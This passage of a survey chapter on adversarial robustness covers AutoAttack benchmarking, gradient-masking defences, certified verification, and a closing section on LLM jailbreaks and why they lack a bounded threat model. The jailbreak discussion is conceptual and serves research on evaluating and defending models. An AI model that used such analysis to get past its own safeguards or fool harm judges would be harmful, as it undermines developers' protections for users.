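Many of the theorems so far concern ideal classifiers or specially constructed data, but an engineer wants to know how often one particular trained network fails under attack. The usual method is to attack the network and count the test images it still classifies correctly.

### Measuring robust accuracy

Results are comparable only if everyone uses the same norm, budget and attacks. RobustBench, the public leaderboard, fixes all three. Its standard set of attacks, AutoAttack, has four parts, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists:

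1. A form of projected gradient descent that raises the cross-entropy loss.
2. The same search aimed at a chosen wrong label, with a loss that stays the same if one multiplies all the network's scores by a constant.
3. A search for the smallest change that reaches a chosen wrong label.
4. Square Attack, which changes random square patches of the image and uses no gradients.

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if the network classifies it correctly and all four attacks fail. The second attack is included because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss can become so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Multiplying a network's scores by 1,000 can cause this without changing its answers. AutoAttack's settings are fixed, so nobody has to tune them for each new defence.

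*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard with normally trained networks of the same or a similar architecture. The best CIFAR-10 model at a maximum-norm budget of 8/255 correctly classified 93.6% of unperturbed images and 75.3% of images under AutoAttack. The table gives averages for each group of models.

| Data and budget | Models | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Accuracy lost to robust training, in points |
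|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, maximum norm, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean norm, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, maximum norm, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, maximum norm, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 |

The ten most robust ImageNet models averaged 77.9% accuracy on unperturbed images. The last column is approximate for the CIFAR data because about half of all comparisons had to use a related architecture.

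### Defences that hide their gradients

A successful attack proves that a network is vulnerable at that image, but when an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy for the same images.

The bound can be very loose. Take the two equally common bell curves with the cut at 0 and a budget of 0.5. The classifier is right 84.1% of the time without an adversary and 69.1% of the time under the best attack. Now suppose it computes its score with a step function that is 1 for positive inputs and −1 for the rest. The slope is zero on both sides of the cut, so a gradient attack leaves every input unchanged, and the measured robust accuracy is 84.1%. The decision boundary has not moved, so the true robust accuracy is still 69.1%. An attack that tries both x − 0.5 and x + 0.5 for each input gives this correct figure.

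In 2018 Anish Athalye and colleagues found that many published defences worked in much this way. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) notes that defences that obscured gradients had scored well on standard tests without making the model less vulnerable. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reported that the evaluations of most proposed defences had soon turned out to be incorrect or incomplete. It recommended using several kinds of attack, checking that each has converged, and designing attacks for the specific defence being tested.

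RobustBench excludes classifiers that make random choices or run an optimisation loop when they classify an image, because such defences often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness. It also accepts results from attacks tailored to a particular model, because a defence can learn to beat a fixed set of attacks.

The position paper *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that many evaluations of defences lacked rigour. It calls robustness to small norm-bounded changes a toy problem that remained largely unsolved after a decade. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a test for hidden gradients that detected them in 11 of 12 configurations known to have them. The paper also evaluates ten leaderboard models in several norms and reports an average worst-case gap of 23.5 percentage points, so a good score in one norm may not carry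 over to another.

### Certified accuracy

A certificate proves that no change within the budget alters the answer. The share of test images with both a correct answer and a certificate is the certified accuracy. An image without a certificate may still be robust, so on any set of test images

$$\text{certified accuracy}\ \le\ \text{true robust accuracy}\ \le\ \text{accuracy under attack}.$$

One cheap way to get a certificate is interval bound propagation, which Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) use in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. It starts with the range of each input entry and computes a range for every neuron, layer by layer. Suppose a network has one input x and the score

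$$\max(0,\,x+1)-\max(0,\,x),$$

and answers 1 if the score is positive. For an input of 0.5 and a budget of 0.6, x lies between −0.1 and 1.1. The first term then lies between 0.9 and 2.1 and the second between 0 and 1.1. The method treats the two ranges as independent, so it allows for a score as low as 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2 and gives no certificate.

The score never actually falls below 0.9, because both terms depend on the same x. An exact verifier can find this by splitting the range at x = 0, where the second neuron switches on. The network is linear on each part, so its lowest score there is easy to compute. But every neuron that can switch may double the number of parts, and exact verification takes exponential time in the worst case.

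For some networks, the two bounds nearly meet. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) tests a CIFAR-10 network trained to be easy to certify on 200 images:

| Maximum-norm budget | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under projected gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 54% | 50% | 51% |
| 2/255 | 54% | 39.5% | 39.5% |

At 1/255, only two of the 200 images are undecided. At 2/255 none are, so we know the exact robust accuracy on these images. With so few images, the figure for the whole test set could easily differ by several points. The new verifier took about five minutes per image. The network's accuracy without attack is also 40 points below the leaderboard's best model's. Melis and colleagues explain that adversarially trained networks are generally hard to certify, so a high measured accuracy usually comes without a useful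 lower bound.

Adversarial training uses attacks to find a lower bound on the worst loss in the ball, then minimises it. Certified training minimises an upper bound instead, and usually reduces ordinary accuracy. Recent methods combine the two. Melis and colleagues train a network to match the output probabilities of an adversarially trained teacher on attacked images, and use interval bounds to keep the network certifiable. This raised certified accuracy by up to 5.4 percentage points compared with matching the teacher's internal features.

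Networks with a controlled Lipschitz constant have the best certified accuracy at the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, according to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026). Such a network needs only a single forward pass to certify an image, as Brau, Piras and colleagues explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), but it is difficult to keep the bound on its constant tight. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives a bound for the whole network, but the product may be far too large. Suppose one layer doubles horizontal distances and halves vertical ones, and the next does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but the two layers together leave all distances unchanged, so their combined constant is actually 1.

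Layers that preserve all lengths avoid this problem. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) found a more efficient way to train them and scaled such networks to between one and two billion parameters. On ImageNet, certified accuracy at a Euclidean budget of 1 was up to 8 percentage points higher than for earlier Lipschitz networks. Unlike randomised smoothing, this method gives certificates that hold with certainty. They are for the Euclidean norm, so they are not directly comparable with the leaderboard's ImageNet results.

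Researchers also disagree about how useful certificates are. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends certification as a way out of the cycle in which each new attack defeats the last defence, and treats resistance to norm-bounded changes as a minimum requirement for security-critical uses. In the position paper *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) warn that the word "guaranteed" can lead users to expect more protection than they get, and that practitioners lack clear criteria for judging certification schemes.

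### Verifying a classifier of sentences

Every point near an image is, at least approximately, another image, but the same is not true of sentences. A language classifier usually turns each sentence into a list of numbers, its embedding, and most such lists do not correspond to any sentence. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call this the embedding gap. Their main example is a filter that recognises when a user asks whether a chatbot is human, which matters because proposed laws would require the chatbot to answer truthfully.

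Their pipeline has six stages:

1. Choose a set of labelled sentences.
2. Alter each sentence in ways that should preserve its meaning, by adding typing errors, changing words or asking a language model to rephrase it.
3. Convert the sentences into embeddings.
4. Define regions of the embedding space, for instance the smallest box around a sentence and its altered versions.
5. Train a small classifier on the embeddings, using the worst point that an attack finds in each box.
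6. Use a verifier to prove that the classifier gives every point in a box the intended label.

Casadio and colleagues embedded each sentence as a list of 30 numbers. They first tried placing a cube of a fixed size around each of the 3,400 training sentences that ask about the chatbot's identity, then generated 144,500 altered sentences to see how many fell inside the cubes. The results below are for a classifier without robust training.

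| Regions | Regions verified | New sentences inside |
|---|---|---|
| Cubes, budget 0.005 | 88.7% | 2.0% |
| Cubes, budget 0.05 | 0% | 38.5% |
| Boxes around sentences with altered words | 1.8% | 47.7% |

A high share of the smallest cubes can be verified, but they contain almost no sentences other than the ones they were built around. On a second data set of medical questions, 97.9% of the small cubes passed verification, yet they contained only 10 of 11,209 new sentences. Making the cubes ten times wider multiplies each cube's volume by 10³⁰, and the verifier then fails.

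The boxes have about the same volume as the larger cubes but fit the sentences better. With training on the boxes and a more precise verifier, the share of verified boxes rose from 1.8% to 45.1%. But the last column counts sentences in all the boxes, even those that failed verification. In a later experiment, which also used rephrasings by a language model, Casadio and colleagues counted only verified boxes. These contained 70.6% of the new medical questions and 21.7% of the new questions about identity. The new questions came from the same kinds of alteration that defined the boxes, so questions that real users phrase differently may fall outside them more often.

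A verified box can also contain a sentence with the wrong meaning. One box for questions about identity contained "You a chump". This was rare, affecting at most 3 of 3,400 boxes in any experiment. But the boxes depend on alterations that may not preserve meaning. Two people checked a sample of the language model's rephrasings of the identity data and judged that only 78% and 70% kept the right label. The proof covers the classifier and the box, but people still have to judge whether the box represents the intended question.

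### Where theorems and experiments corrected each other

Theory has given experimenters limits on robustness that do not depend on any particular network. The transport bounds were zero for the pairs of CIFAR-10 classes that researchers tested at 8/255, so they set no limit there. Zhang and Evans's 2021 estimate, which accounts for ambiguous labels, is stricter. It put the limit at 82% robust accuracy, when the best network of the time reached 66%. The best model in Bunzel's comparison has closed more than half of that gap. The estimate assumed that a classifier gets at least 8% of unperturbed images wrong, but this model gets only 6.4% wrong, so its limit should be somewhat higher.

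Theory has also explained some measurements, such as the sparser saliency maps that follow maximum-norm training. Experiments have shown that some theoretical assumptions are unrealistic, such as the isoperimetric theorems' premise that images fill the space evenly. For small budgets, theory predicts that robustness reduces ordinary accuracy only slightly if the learner can choose any region. In Bunzel's comparison, CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 lose 7.6 points on average. This doesn't refute the theorem, because these networks have a fixed architecture and a limited sample, and nobody knows whether 8/255 is small enough for the prediction to apply.

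Melis and colleagues report that certified training with tighter upper bounds on the worst loss has consistently produced worse networks than training with the loose interval bounds. This was unexpected, because a tighter bound is closer to the loss that training is meant to minimise. One explanation is that tighter bounds make the objective less continuous and harder to optimise. How tight a bound is on a fixed network therefore does not determine how useful it is for training one.

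### Language models have no natural ball

The norm ball limits an attack on an image classifier to small changes in the picture, because replacing a cat with a dog is not an attack. Rando and colleagues call resistance to attacks within the ball necessary but not sufficient for security. For example, someone who puts a sticker on a road sign does not have to keep the change to each pixel within 8/255.

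A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce harmful content despite its safeguards. The developer wants the model never to produce such content, whatever the prompt, so there is no original input that the attack must stay close to. Without a limit on prompts, a single successful prompt makes the worst case a failure, so the worst-case risk cannot distinguish a model with one obscure weakness from a model with thousands.

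The loss is equally hard to define. Evaluators often ask another language model whether an answer is harmful, and that judge can be mistaken or open to attack. Because text is discrete, gradients are not very useful for finding better attacks, and Rando and colleagues report that people still find stronger attacks than automated searches do. An attacker with access to the model's weights can also retrain it, which the usual theory of adversarial examples does not cover.

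Rando and colleagues discuss the opposing view that researchers have simply moved from artificial problems to real ones. They accept that demonstrating a real vulnerability is useful even when nobody can define harm exactly. For scientific understanding, they recommend narrower problems with formal definitions, such as the norm balls used earlier for images. The sentence filter is one such problem, although it covers a small classifier and not a chatbot's free-form answers.

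The 2025 International AI Safety Report, by a committee chaired by Yoshua Bengio, was similarly cautious. Bungert and colleagues quote its assessment that better understanding of how models work internally had helped both attackers and defenders "without a clear winner".

### Have the theorems improved defences?

The leaderboard gives good reason to doubt the practical value of the newer theory. All the models in Bunzel's comparison use adversarial training, which Madry and colleagues put in its standard form before most of the theorems on optimal boundaries appeared. Methods derived from the newer theory have so far shown their advantage mainly in smaller experiments. For example, the input-convex attack network of Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues gave the strongest overall robustness among the methods they compared, but they were not trying to build a state-of-the-art system. They note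 that their methods could be combined with the extra techniques that leading systems use. If the combination outperformed those techniques alone, that would be stronger evidence of practical value.

Certified defences such as randomised smoothing and Lipschitz networks are the main exception, because their guarantees are themselves theorems.

Defenders of the theory also reply that a leaderboard only ranks existing networks. García Trillos and colleagues argue that knowing what is attainable would help engineers, who have to choose a budget before training. Trying several budgets takes a lot of computation because each requires a full run of adversarial training, and a lower bound computed from the data could rule some out in advance. They add that the bound may be fairly tight for networks with billions of parameters, which come closer to the theory's unrestricted learner.

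For images, that hope is still untested at the budgets people use. A bound of zero does not rule out any budget, and it does not show how much of the remaining error a trainable network could remove. A more informative bound would have to account for new images as well as the training set, and for what a network can learn from a limited number of examples.
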